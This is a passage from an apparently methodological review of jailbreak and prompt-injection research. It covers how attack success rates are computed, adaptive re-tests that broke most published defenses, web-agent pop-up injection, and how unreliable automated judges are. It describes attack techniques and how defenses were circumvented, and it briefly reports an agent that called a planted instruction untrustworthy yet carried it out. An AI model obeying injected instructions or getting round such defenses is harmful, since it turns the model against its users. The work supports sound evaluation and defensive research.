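Attack results also disagree because papers test on different subsets of requests. Beyer and colleagues found subsets of 40, 50, 100 and 159 requests in attack papers. Researchers take subsets to save computation, to concentrate on harder requests or to drop poor ones. Concentrating on harder requests can change a score a great deal. If an attack succeeds on 90% of the easy requests and 40% of the hard ones, and 60% of the list is easy, it scores 70% on the full list and 40% on a subset of hard requests. Another attack that scores 60% on the full list would look better than the first attack's 40% on the subset, but it may be worse.

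When researchers don't document which requests they used for training, a later user can mix training and test items without knowing it. If someone trains an attack on 416 of AdvBench's 520 requests and someone else tests it on a random 50 of the 520, on average 40 of those 50 will have been in the training set.

An unusual number of requests can come from a sensible rule. Feng and colleagues get 159 by keeping only the standard items from HarmBench's test split, although the published totals imply 160. Others can repeat this rule, and it respects the benchmark's split. Beyer and colleagues point out that ad hoc subsets save less computation than they seem to, because everyone who wants a fair comparison has to rerun all the older attacks on the new subset.

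### Comparing one try with 392

Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023) proposed an attack that varies the target model's decoding settings and leaves the request unchanged. They reported that it succeeded on 89% of requests against the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, compared with 31% for GCG.

Chouldechova and colleagues examined how the two figures were produced. For each request, the new attack drew eight answers at each of 49 settings, 392 in all. A scoring model picked the most promising answer, and the judge checked that one. GCG ran for 500 search steps and then drew a single answer from its final prompt.

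If a request has a probability p of success on one try, and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

| Success on one try | 8 tries | 50 tries | 392 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 4.9% | 32.4% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 39.5% | 98.1% |
| 5% | 33.7% | 92.3% | 100.0% |

With 392 tries, a request that works once in a hundred attempts almost always counts as a success. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG the same number of tries by testing 392 of the 500 prompts that it produces during its search. Beyer and colleagues score GCG in a similar way, judging the prompt at every step and counting a success if any prompt works.

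Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same 100 requests, drawing 49 answers at every setting to separate the effect of the settings from the effect of repetition. The success rate for a single try stayed near 20% at almost every setting and changed only at the highest temperatures, which make a model's word choice more random. The chance that at least one of the 49 answers succeeded rose with randomness. These results partly contradict the original claim that some decoding settings make a model more vulnerable.

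A higher temperature can raise best-of-many success without changing the average success on one try, because it spreads the chances of success over more requests. Suppose that at a low temperature a model always complies with 20 of 100 requests and never with the other 80. The ASR is 20%, no matter how many times each request is tried. If at a high temperature the model complies with each request 20% of the time, one-try success is still 20%, but with 49 tries per request nearly all 100 succeed. The change in the experiment was less extreme. Many requests became less likely to succeed on a single try, while others went from almost no chance to a small one.

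Attack success fell only modestly when a separate scoring model, rather than the final judge, picked the answer, so fitting to the judge doesn't explain much of the 89% success rate. But Huang and colleagues trained both in the same way, on different data from the same source, so a more independent judge might have disagreed more with the scoring model.

There are other fair ways to compare effort besides counting answers. GCG needs access to the model's parameters and a long search before its single answer, while the other attack needs only answers and control over the settings. If an attacker can recognize a good answer and nobody blocks them, they can keep trying, so the relevant figure is how often at least one of many tries succeeds. If the provider closes accounts after a few suspicious requests, the success rate on a single try is closer to what matters. The comparison is misleading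 when the two attacks get different numbers of tries.

HarmBench avoids the mismatch by averaging over an attack's prompts for each behavior instead of checking whether any one of them succeeds. It also has the target model answer deterministically, so resending a prompt gives the same answer. This makes scores comparable, but it doesn't measure what an attacker could gain by resending prompts to a model that samples its answers.

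### Repeating the plain request

If extra tries alone can raise success rates so much, an attack should at least beat repeating the unmodified request. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this on the 160 requests from the large comparison by Chu and colleagues, in which 17 attacks got about 50 tries each but the unmodified requests were tried only once.

| Method on Llama 2 7B chat | Tries | ASR |
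|---|---|---|
| Plain request, Chu and colleagues | 1 | 31% |
| Plain request at high temperature, Chouldechova and colleagues | 50 | 83% |
| Best of the 17 attacks, Chu and colleagues | About 50 | 88% |

Most of the other attacks scored below 60% on this model, which at face value is worse than asking the original question 50 times.

Chouldechova and colleagues don't claim that repetition works as well as the best attack, because the 83% and the 88% come from different judges. They expect the two judges to agree in most cases. The 5-point difference is also within the margin of error for 160 requests. More seriously, many of these requests are not clearly harmful, so repetition may work less well on a stricter list. Each extra try also gives the judge another chance to mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the result is weak evidence of how newer models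 respond to repetition.

Even so, the experiment gives a reason to compare an attack that gets 50 tries with 50 tries of the plain request. If the plain request gets only one try, successes that repetition alone would have produced are counted as the attack's. Chouldechova and colleagues want new attacks to clearly beat repeated sampling, and propose a tougher baseline that also makes a random change to the request on each try. Requests that never succeed through repetition alone are the most informative for this comparison.

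Checking older papers in this way is usually impossible. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the saved results were not detailed enough, and they found that many papers define attack success rate ambiguously or leave its calculation out of the published code. If researchers published the outcome of every try for every request, readers could calculate the success rate for any number of tries.

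### What a finite list can show about thousands of tries

Some researchers plot success against the number of tries to predict how often an attacker would succeed with many more. Several found that the share of requests on which every try has failed shrinks roughly as a power of the number of tries. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) reported that this share later begins to shrink exponentially, which is much faster.

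Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the change is consistent with an effect of the list's size. The share of unbroken requests after N tries is an average over the P requests on the list:

unbroken share = (1/P) × the sum of (1 − p_b)ᴺ,

where p_b is the chance that one try succeeds on request b. The easier requests drop out of the sum as N grows. Eventually only the hardest one matters, and the curve becomes (1 − p_hardest)ᴺ / P, which is exponential whatever the model is like.

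Suppose a list contains ten requests, each about a different soup. Nine of the requests each succeed on one try in ten, and the tenth has a different success rate.

| Tries | ASR if the tenth never succeeds | If it succeeds once in 1,000 tries | If it is like the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58.6% | 58.7% | 65.1% |
| 100 | 90.0% | 90.9% | 100.0% |
| 1,000 | 90.0% | 96.3% | 100.0% |
| 10,000 | 90.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

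From 100 tries onward, the differences between the columns and nearly all the movement within them come from a single soup.

Biroli tested the argument on the first 400 AdvBench requests, with up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each. The curve followed a smooth law at first, then departed from it once the hardest request dominated. When Biroli recalculated the curve for random subsets of the list, the departure came after fewer tries for smaller subsets, as expected if the list causes it. For the smaller of two Qwen models, the departure came at roughly 100 tries under a lenient judge. Under a stricter judge, it didn't come within 10,000 tries, and extrapolating from the fitted law gives about 20,000.

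Before the break, the curve didn't follow a fixed power law either, because its slope kept getting steeper. Under Biroli's three ways of labeling answers, a power law fitted to the first 100 tries misjudged the share of requests still unbroken after more tries, up to 10,000, by a factor of between 1.4 and 20. Biroli's own law was off by a factor of at most about 1.2. Biroli also fitted the law to a random half of the requests and predicted the other half, which worked about as well under the stricter labels. This is a proper held-out test, but an easy one, because a random split of AdvBench puts near-duplicates in both halves.

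The evidence comes from a single list of harmful behaviors and from open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most of the experiments added random noise inside the model instead of changing the text, and the judges disagreed a great deal about which answers were harmful. However, the arithmetic doesn't depend on these details and applies to every fixed list.

When an attack gets N tries per request, the result depends mainly on requests where about one try in N succeeds. A benchmark can only show how the attack's success changes with more tries if it contains enough of these requests. If 1% of requests are that hard, AdvBench would have about five, and a random 50-item subset would have none about 60% of the time.

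## Re-tests of defenses with attacks fitted to them

Many defense papers report an attack success rate (ASR) close to zero on a fixed set of attacks. This can mean that the defense works, or that its developers fitted it to the attacks they tested it with. Several groups have since re-tested published defenses with attacks fitted to them, and most of the ASRs were no longer close to zero.

### What a defense can be fitted to

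Suppose the developer who banned soup recipes trains the model to refuse the ten listed requests and the altered versions that one attack produced. The model may learn to refuse those prompts and little else. It may learn to recognize that attack's style but still comply when someone uses another. Or, if the attack always tried to make the model begin with "Sure, here is a soup recipe", it may learn only to avoid that sentence.

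The target sentence matters because many automated attacks search for a prompt that makes the model likely to start its reply with that sentence, rather than searching for a harmful answer directly. The behavior list supplies a target sentence for each request, worded as the start of a compliant answer. Nearly all the target sentences in HarmBench start with "Sure, here". A model that has learned to avoid those words will hinder the search, even if it would comply in other words.

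The evidence that several safety-trained models avoid such openings comes from a harmless request that Beyer and colleagues used, for a blog post about a software library. They measured how unlikely each model found an opening of the "Sure, here's a blog post" kind, using the average loss

loss = −(1/T) × the sum of log p(token t) over the T tokens of the opening,

where p(token t) is the probability that the model gives to a token after the request and the tokens before it. A model that gives every token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.7, while one that gives every token a probability of one in a thousand has a loss of 6.9. There was nothing to refuse, so the extremely high losses of the safety-trained models suggest that they had learned to avoid the wording itself. The test used only one request, and ordinary models differed too, since some of them simply don't talk that way.

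R2D2, a defense that Mazeika and colleagues published with HarmBench, is a good example of fitting to a kind of attack. They didn't train it on fixed prompts. They kept a pool of 180 attack prompts and, at each of 500 training steps, used GCG to improve eight of them against the current version of the model. The training then rewarded a fixed refusal and penalized the target sentence:

penalty = −log(1 − p(target sentence | prompt)).

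The penalty is 2.3 if the model gives the target sentence a probability of 0.9, and only 0.01 if the probability is 0.01.

GCG succeeded against R2D2 only 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. R2D2 also did better than a similar model without this training on every attack in the comparison, but the gains were smaller for attacks unlike GCG. Beyer and colleagues point out that R2D2 was fairly robust to AutoDAN, which aims at the same target sentences, but remained vulnerable to PAIR, which relies on them much less. The training seems to have made R2D2 better at avoiding those sentences than at avoiding harmful output in general.

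Newer models also resist some attacks much better than others. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) reports tests of 30 attacks on ten models, using AdvBench requests. The average ASR for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was 29.5%, but six attacks never worked and one worked 94% of the time. Half of the attacks never worked on GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, but one worked 82% of the time. These results don't prove that OpenAI fitted the models to particular attacks, but a tester who used only the six failed attacks would have seen no sign that GPT-5.1 was vulnerable. Results can also differ between versions of a single attack. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that a developer who patches a model against the reported version of an attack may miss requests on which other versions still work.

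### The precedent from image classification

Researchers who defended image classifiers against deliberately altered pictures had the same trouble years earlier. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) write that variants of known, simple attacks regularly broke defenses from leading conferences, citing Athalye and colleagues (2018) and Tramèr and colleagues (2020). Training on pictures altered in advance gave little protection against new attacks. Running the attack during training, against the current version of the model, helped, but only against the kind of alteration used in training. R2D2 applied this method to language models and had the same limit.

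Adaptive testing was easier with images. Researchers agreed on how much an attacker could change a picture, and algorithms that needed little compute found successful changes better than people could. Researchers have no agreed limit for changes to text, and skilled people still often beat the algorithms. Nasr and colleagues think researchers went back to fixed prompts, or to general-purpose attacks with small budgets, because automated attacks on text are weak and need a lot of compute.

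### Twelve published defenses

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reported adaptive attacks on 12 published defenses. Some defenses add instructions to the prompt or train the model on examples of attacks. Others use a separate detector or a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. The ASR was near zero for most of the 12 defenses in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks raised it above 90% for most of the 12.

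| Defense | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting (added instructions) | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (added instructions) | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign (training) | 2% | 96% |

These three defenses protect AI agents against planted instructions (prompt injection), and their scores come from the AgentDojo benchmark. Attacks on PIGuard, a detector, succeeded 71% of the time, a lower rate than for most defenses. Attacks on MELON, which relies on a hidden check, succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about it and 95% of the time when the attacker had read the paper.

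Only two of the 12 defenses, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were tested on harmful requests from a behavior list. RPO adds optimized text to the prompt, and Circuit Breakers trains a model to disrupt its internal processing when it starts to produce a harmful answer. On HarmBench, the strongest attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers.

Circuit Breakers had already failed one re-test. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), which introduced the defense, reported high reliability against unseen attacks. Its tests included a powerful attack that manipulates the model's internal representation of the prompt, which succeeded 15.7% of the time against one protected model and 9.6% against the other. A month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) reported a 100% success rate against both models after making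 three simple changes to the same attack, with no tuning. The attack requires a copy of the model, so the result mattered mainly for open models. The 2025 re-test showed that attacks using only text could also defeat the defense.

Automated judges could have inflated some of these figures. Beyer and colleagues cite evidence that judges mislabel answers as harmful more often when the answers come from Circuit Breakers models than when they come from other models. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand to rule out such errors.

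Part of the rise may also come from comparing one-try success with best-of-many success, because one of the adaptive methods made at least 160 tries at each case. If every case were equally easy, a fixed attack that works on 2% of tries would succeed at least once on 96% of cases after 160 independent tries. Real cases differ in difficulty, so repetition would achieve less. Repeating the fixed attacks as many times would show how much of the rise is due to adaptation.

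### Agents in 2026

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares seven existing defenses with its own, RETA, against five kinds of fixed attack and six adaptive ones on AgentDojo. The table gives the highest ASR among the fixed attacks and among the adaptive ones for agents running on Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model.

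| Defense | Highest fixed ASR | Highest adaptive ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 57.5% |
| Spotlighting | 45.7% | 52.5% |
| DataSentinel | 33.6% | 50.0% |
| PromptGuard | 31.2% | 57.5% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 25.5% | 27.5% |
| MELON | 6.0% | 30.0% |
| PIGuard | 5.7% | 50.0% |
| MetaSecAlign | 4.5% | 25.0% |
| RETA | 3.3% | 7.5% |

For the seven existing defenses, the average rose from 21.7% under fixed attacks to 41.8% under adaptive ones, but the two averages cover different cases. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases. The adaptive attacks, which require far more resources, ran on 40 that He and colleagues had picked because the undefended model was vulnerable there. PIGuard's 5.7% under fixed attacks corresponds to 24 failures. If all 24 were among the 40 selected cases, its fixed-attack rate on those cases would be 60%, and there would be no rise to explain. That is unlikely, but the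 published averages don't rule it out. Reporting the fixed-attack results separately for the 40 cases would show whether the rate rose on the same cases, without running more attacks.

It is safer to compare each defense with the undefended model on the same cases. PIGuard lowered the highest ASR from 46.2% to 5.7% under fixed attacks, a reduction of 88%, but the reduction was only 13% under adaptive attacks. MetaSecAlign's reduction fell from 90% to 57%. Prompt Sandwiching reduced ASR by about half under both kinds of attack.

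Most re-tests use new test cases and adapt the attack to the defense at the same time. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) separates these two changes. It tests web agents' defenses against deceptive pop-ups on an older public set, on its own new pages, and on versions of those pages adapted to each defense. The older pop-ups state the malicious task openly, whereas the new ones look like ordinary notices. The table shows how often an agent that sees only screenshots completed the attacker's task.

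| Defense | Older fixed set | New fixed pages | Adapted pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 92.0% | – |
| WARD-2B (detector) | 0.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard (detector) | 17.3% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction (checks each action) | 32.7% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| ICD (examples in the prompt) | 0.0% | 36.9% | 69.8% |

WARD-2B was perfect on the older set but useless on the new pages, even before they were adapted. It apparently hadn't learned to detect pop-ups that hide their purpose. SnapGuard's performance fell slightly on the new pages and much further on the adapted ones. Without a test on the unadapted new pages, both failures would have looked like the result of adaptation. The adapted figures also don't have the best-of-many problem, because the search ended with one page per case and the researchers then ran that page three more times.

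In this comparison, the older set contains only downloads, while the new pages also include sign-in forms and permission requests. This difference explains little of the change in WARD-2B's results, because the undefended agent failed at similar rates on both sets.

The researchers also retrained WARD-2B on their attack pages. Its failure rate on those pages fell to zero, but it raised an alarm on 38.9% of harmless pop-ups, up from 1.1%. For agents that can also read the page's code, the false alarm rate rose to 76.7%. The detector had apparently learned to flag pop-ups that looked like the ones in the study. It would be the best defense in the comparison if judged only by the attack success rate on the fixed pages.

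### The same requests under new attacks

Nasr and colleagues kept the original papers' benchmarks where they could, and used HarmBench for the two defenses against harmful requests. Because the behaviors stayed the same, their re-tests show that defenses overfit to attacks, but not whether the defenses also overfit to the listed behaviors.

Circuit Breakers' developers followed HarmBench's rules and chose their settings on the validation items. But they used fixed attack prompts to choose them, and the rules don't prevent developers from tuning a defense to a particular kind of attack.

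How much the gap matters depends on the result. In the soup example, an adaptive re-test finds cleverer ways to ask for the same ten soups. If the model gives out all ten recipes, it doesn't matter whether it had memorized refusals for them, because it is unlikely to withhold an eleventh. If it gives out only one, the defense may be strong, or the model may have seen these ten soups in training. An ASR of 100% on HarmBench is therefore convincing evidence that a defense fails, even without new behaviors, while a low adaptive ASR still needs to be confirmed on requests that the developer hasn't seen.

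Experiments with new requests, by contrast, usually don't fit the attacks to the defense. Young's guard models, for example, were tested on new prompts that nobody had adapted to them. A full test would change the requests and the attacks separately, as the web-agent study did with its pages, and then change both together.

### What fixed tests and broken defenses are still good for

A defense that determined attackers can break may still stop others. Nasr and colleagues say this about detectors, which are easy to add and block some unsophisticated attempts. Most people who want harmful instructions from a model won't spend a day trying to get them, so the attack success rate (ASR) of well-known attacks may be the more relevant measure of how well a defense stops them.

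A defense can also make attacks take more work. Nasr and colleagues deliberately left this out because they wanted to know only whether each defense could be broken. They argue that a defense shouldn't count as secure if a cluster of ordinary GPUs can overcome it in 24 hours. That is a sensible standard for security, but a company that can detect and close suspicious accounts may gain a lot from forcing attackers to make hundreds of attempts. Some evidence on effort comes from He and colleagues, who report that successful attacks on Qwen3-4B needed a median of 19 rounds against RETA and 11 against MetaSecAlign. A round means something different for each attack, so these numbers can't be converted into money.

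The cost argument is weaker if attackers can reuse their work, because someone has to pay for the search only once and attacking each further victim then costs almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues tried adapted pages that had worked on one agent, unchanged, on agents built on two other models behind the same defenses. The pages still worked 84% to 95% of the time on average, depending on the agent.

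An advantage of fixed tests is that everyone can afford to run exactly the same one. Scores from adaptive attacks are hard to compare because they depend on the attacker's skill and budget, and Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the 12 defenses by their results. For example, MetaSecAlign failed 96% of the time in their re-test but at most 25% of the time in the one by He and colleagues, who used smaller models and, for their strongest attack, at most 200 runs per case.

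Fixed tests would be useful for choosing among defenses if they ranked them correctly, as old image benchmarks are for choosing among classifiers. But He and colleagues found that PIGuard, by average ASR, was second best of eight defenses against fixed attacks and worst against adaptive ones, on both models they tested. Under adaptive attacks it was no better than having no defense. The fixed and adaptive tests did agree on the two best defenses on Qwen3-4B, RETA and MetaSecAlign, when defenses were ranked by highest rather than average ASR.

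Fixed tests are most reliable when a defense fails them. One fixed attack succeeded 45.7% of the time against Qwen3-4B with Spotlighting, which was enough to show, without an adaptive attack, that the defense did little for that model. Researchers could reasonably screen defenses with fixed attacks, which take less work, and run adaptive attacks only on the defenses that pass.

### Defenses tested adaptively from the start

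RETA is one of the few defenses whose makers published results against adaptive attacks with the method. It trains an agent to check, before each action, whether the action follows from the user's own task. With RETA, the average attack success rate over the six adaptive attacks was 2.9% on Qwen3-4B and 3.8% on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 32.1% and 14.2% without a defense. No single attack reached a 10% success rate against RETA.

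He and colleagues also tested which attacks the training data had to include. When they trained the model only on fixed attacks, the strongest adaptive attack still succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the undefended model. Training on a wide variety of generated attacks lowered this to 17.5%, and the complete method lowered it to 7.5%. Generated attacks helped only if they were varied. In an earlier trial, the attack generator had settled on two templates, and training on its output raised the ASR of one unfamiliar kind of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%. This is fairly direct evidence that a defense can overfit to a kind of attack, because the training data changed while the model and the test stayed the same.

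RETA's test also avoids some of the doubt about familiar behaviors, because He and colleagues trained it on shopping, software and daily-life tasks and tested it on banking, travel, office and messaging tasks. In tests on two other benchmarks, which used only fixed attacks, the ASR against RETA was 9.1% and 0.1%, compared with more than 55% on both against the undefended model.

The adaptive attacks may have been too weak, however. With no defense in place, the strongest one succeeded on only 57.5% of the 40 selected cases, even though at least one fixed template had worked on each of them. Trying all the templates in turn would have done better. Against RETA, the same adaptive attack succeeded on 3 of 40 cases, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%. On Qwen3-4B, the agent with RETA also completed the user's task less often under adaptive attack than the agent with MetaSecAlign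 (55.8% against 69.2%). In some of the remaining failures, the agent with RETA correctly described the planted instruction as untrustworthy and then carried it out. No outside group with a larger budget has reported a re-test.

WARD shows why such a re-test should use a different kind of attack. According to Zhang and colleagues, its developers had hardened it against adaptive changes to text, but it still failed on the Zhang team's new fixed pages about as often as a system with no defense.

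Large commercial models seem to keep more of their resistance. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports roughly 50,000 fixed-template attempts on each model, of which 17 succeeded against Fable 5 (0.04%) and 80 against Opus 4.8 (0.17%). The strongest attack that adjusted to the models' answers succeeded in 5.0% and 8.5% of attempts, respectively. Those rates are far below the success rates against the 12 published defenses, though they are 50 to 125 times the fixed-template rates. Because these rates are per attempt, an attacker who keeps trying would get harmful answers to a larger share of requests. The attacks that adjusted to answers were also general-purpose, which makes them a milder test than an attack designed around a known defense.

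## Human checks of the judges that score success

A judge's mistakes can easily distort success rates of a few percent, like those for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. If a judge wrongly counts one failed attack in twenty as a success, it will report a success rate of about 5% for a model that never gave a harmful answer. Researchers can measure such mistakes by having people label some of the same answers, and several groups did so in 2025 and 2026. The judges' agreement with people ranged from about 90% to little better than chance, largely because the groups labeled very different kinds of answers.

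### Kinds of judge and definitions of success

Researchers still judge success by matching refusal phrases because it costs nothing and always gives the same verdict on the same answer. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) takes its main results from a judge that counts an answer as a success if it has at least ten characters, contains none of 30 refusal phrases, and isn't an error or block message from the provider. The paper sensibly also reports every result under a language-model judge.

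Some early studies reused toxicity filters to judge whether attacks succeeded. Mu (2026) points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that these filters work badly because a harmful answer can be polite and an abusive one can be useless.

| Kind of judge | Example | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Word matching | Lists of refusal phrases | Counts any answer without a listed phrase |
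| Trained classifier | HarmBench's, built on Llama 2 13B | Gives a yes or no learned from labeled answers |
| Prompted general model | JailbreakBench's | Gives one overall verdict, following written instructions |
| Rubric | StrongREJECT's | Checks for refusal, then rates how specific and convincing the answer is |
| Split request | JADES | Breaks the request into weighted sub-questions and scores each |

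These judges also define success differently, so they can disagree about an answer and all be correct under their own definitions. Suppose a model that shouldn't give out soup recipes lists the right ingredients for leek soup but leaves out the quantities and cooking times. A word matcher counts this as a success, and so does HarmBench's rule, because the answer is a clear attempt. JailbreakRadar, another prompted judge, would accept it as relevant and partly informative. StrongREJECT would give it a middling score. JailMeter, which first extracts the relevant parts of an answer and then checks whether they are complete enough, might reject it.

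In 2024, Souly and colleagues found that many attacks with high published success rates produced answers of little use. Researchers have since moved toward stricter definitions of success.

### How a judge's mistakes change the score

Let a be the true success rate. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge counts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts. Real successes make up a fraction a of the answers and failures make up the other 1 − a, so the score that Chouldechova and colleagues derive for a judge is, on average,

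expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

If the true success rate is 5%, a judge with a TPR of 97% and an FPR of 10% reports a rate of about 14% (4.85% true positives plus 9.5% false positives). This is nearly triple the true rate, even though the judge seems good, and two thirds of the reported successes are false.

| True success rate | Reported ASR (TPR 97%, FPR 10%) | Share of reported successes that are false |
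|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.9% | 91% |
| 5% | 14.4% | 66% |
| 20% | 27.4% | 29% |
| 50% | 53.5% | 9% |
| 90% | 88.3% | 1% |

The same judge is therefore adequate for showing that a defense is broken and nearly useless for showing that one is excellent.

Anyone who knows the two error rates can reverse the calculation:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For the example, (14.35 − 10) / (97 − 10) gives the true rate of 5%. In practice, researchers have to estimate the error rates, and at low success rates the result depends heavily on those estimates. If they estimated the 10% FPR by labeling 100 failures, its margin of error is about 6 points. With an FPR of 4%, the same reported score would mean a true rate of 11%, and with an FPR of 16%, the formula gives a negative number.

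Comparisons between target models are less reliable when the judge's error rates differ between them. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both comply half the time. If the judge's true and false positive rates are 76% and 16% on the first system and 90% and 30% on the second, the measured compliance rates are 46% and 60%, even though the judge is 80% accurate on both.

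Such differences occur in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that Claude 2.1 had a distinctive way of answering safely, which both a rule-based judge and one based on GPT-4 often misclassified as compliance. Errors can also vary with the attack. Attacks that add nonsense text to a request may make the target model ramble, and some judges classify the rambling as harmful content. In their study of decoding settings, Huang and colleagues had to filter out answers that contained only a control marker because their judge flagged them.

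### False successes over many tries

False successes accumulate over repeated tries, just as real ones do. If an attack gets K tries at a request and all of them fail, the judge wrongly counts at least one as a success with probability 1 − (1 − FPR)ᴷ, where FPR is the judge's false positive rate and its mistakes are assumed to be independent. With an FPR of 1% and 100 tries, the probability is 63%.

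A judge's mistakes tend to cluster on particular requests. If a judge with an average false positive rate of 1% is always wrong about one request in a hundred and never about the others, 100 tries per request still produce a false success on only 1% of requests. The true figure will usually fall between 1% and the 63% expected if mistakes were independent, and measuring it requires human labels.

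Attacks that get more tries than their competitors also get more wrong verdicts from the judge. Some attacks use a judge's verdicts to guide their search. Such an attack may learn to produce harmless answers that the judge marks as harmful, because the search can't distinguish these from harmful ones.

### An audit in which judges did little better than chance

The largest set of human labels comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, by Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (March 2026). They drew 100 requests at random from HarmBench and ran five attacks on four open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 32B and two versions of Google's Gemma 3). The attacks were simply asking repeatedly, GCG, PAIR, a version of GCG that uses a judge's verdicts in its search, and Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 random variations of each request.

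A StrongREJECT judge scored every answer, and people then labeled only the answers it flagged as harmful. They used a five-point scale and counted any answer rated "partial compliance" or higher as harmful, even if its information was wrong. The researchers labeled 2,370 answers themselves and bought 4,272 labels from Labelbox. They reviewed 90 of the purchased labeling assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

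The two batches add up to 6,642, the figure in the abstract, so the 6,442 elsewhere in the paper is probably a misprint. The paper also gives 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, so either the counts or the percentages are swapped. The counts are more likely to be right, because the paper also reports that higher harm ratings were rarer. If so, only about 22% of the answers that StrongREJECT's judge flagged were harmful.

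Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges (HarmBench's classifier, LlamaGuard-3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge) on 2,746 of the answers, half of them harmful for each combination of attack and model. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 53% in one passage and 57% in another. On repeated plain requests, HarmBench's classifier correctly classified 45% of Llama's answers and 58% of those from the larger Gemma model. Changing the score at which a judge flags an answer didn't help much.

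"Coin flip" fairly describes the judges' accuracy on these answers, but not on all the answers they score. Most attempts end in a plain refusal, and the StrongREJECT filter had already removed nearly all of those. Suppose 95% of answers are refusals that a judge always recognizes, and it guesses on the rest. Its overall accuracy is 97.5%, but every success it reports comes from the 5% where it guesses. A judge can therefore be highly accurate in an ordinary validation and near chance in this audit, which covers the cases that determine the ASR.

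Because of the filter, nobody labeled the answers that StrongREJECT's judge rated safe, so the study can't show how many real successes the judge missed.

Schwinn and colleagues correct each attack's ASR by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also considered harmful. In their main example, Best-of-N had the highest ASR before the correction and the lowest after it. Such a reversal doesn't require extreme numbers. If the judge's precision were 20% on an attack with a 90% ASR, the corrected ASR would be 18%, lower than the 30% for an attack with a 60% ASR and 50% precision.

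This correction may be too harsh on Best-of-N. It is right for an attacker who stops at the first flagged answer. But if a request produces ten flagged answers, and each has an independent 20% chance of being harmful, at least one is harmful 89% of the time. Schwinn and colleagues plot this probability and recommend collecting several flagged answers per request. Best-of-N's last place in their ranking is good evidence that its published scores contain many false successes, but weaker evidence that an attacker who collects several flagged answers would do worse with it than with other methods.

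Schwinn and colleagues also looked at whether the answers an attack produces become more harmful as its search goes on. Human ratings of the flagged answers stayed about level throughout, again partly because the filter had removed most of the refusals from the early stages. They suggest that these attacks mainly overcome the refusal and do little to make the content more harmful.

### The 41 "reliable" behaviors

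Schwinn and colleagues also propose ReliableBench, a shorter list of the 41 behaviors on which the judges were most accurate. Average accuracy on these is 70%. However, they picked the behaviors by accuracy on their own labels and describe no check on new labels. They show that the gain holds across attacks and target models, but those comparisons use the same labels.

Some of the gain must be luck, for the same reason that the best-scoring of 20 attack variants does worse on new requests. If the behaviors were ranked on the balanced set, each had about 27 answers. With that few, even if all 100 behaviors were equally easy to judge, picking the top 41 would raise the average by roughly 5 to 9 points, depending on how often the judges make the same mistakes. The reported rise is 13 to 17 points, so a real difference probably remains. Labeling a few hundred new answers to the 41 behaviors would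 show how large it is.

Even if the gain is confirmed, a list of easily judged behaviors would cover fewer kinds of harm. Schwinn and colleagues suspect that subtle propaganda is harder to judge than explicit violence. If so, the list would leave out some of the harms that are hardest to notice.

### The same classifier in other audits

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, June 2026) tested four judges on 596 answers, each labeled by three people. HarmBench's developers had assembled these answers to validate their classifier. The last column below is calculated from the published precision and recall (also called TPR).

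| Judge | Precision | Recall | ASR it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, prompted | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |
| *Human majority* | | | *45%* |

The same 596 answers could give a success rate of 3% or 53%, depending on the judge. The classifier flagged too many answers as harmful, and the prompted models missed most of the harmful ones. But the prompted models were small, and Gao concedes that different instructions might have improved their recall. Mu gave JailbreakBench's instructions to a 27-billion-parameter model and tested it on 330 answers without refusals. The published scores imply that this model caught about 75% of the successes and wrongly counted 12% of the failures as successes. Prompted judges in general are probably better than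 Gao's table suggests.

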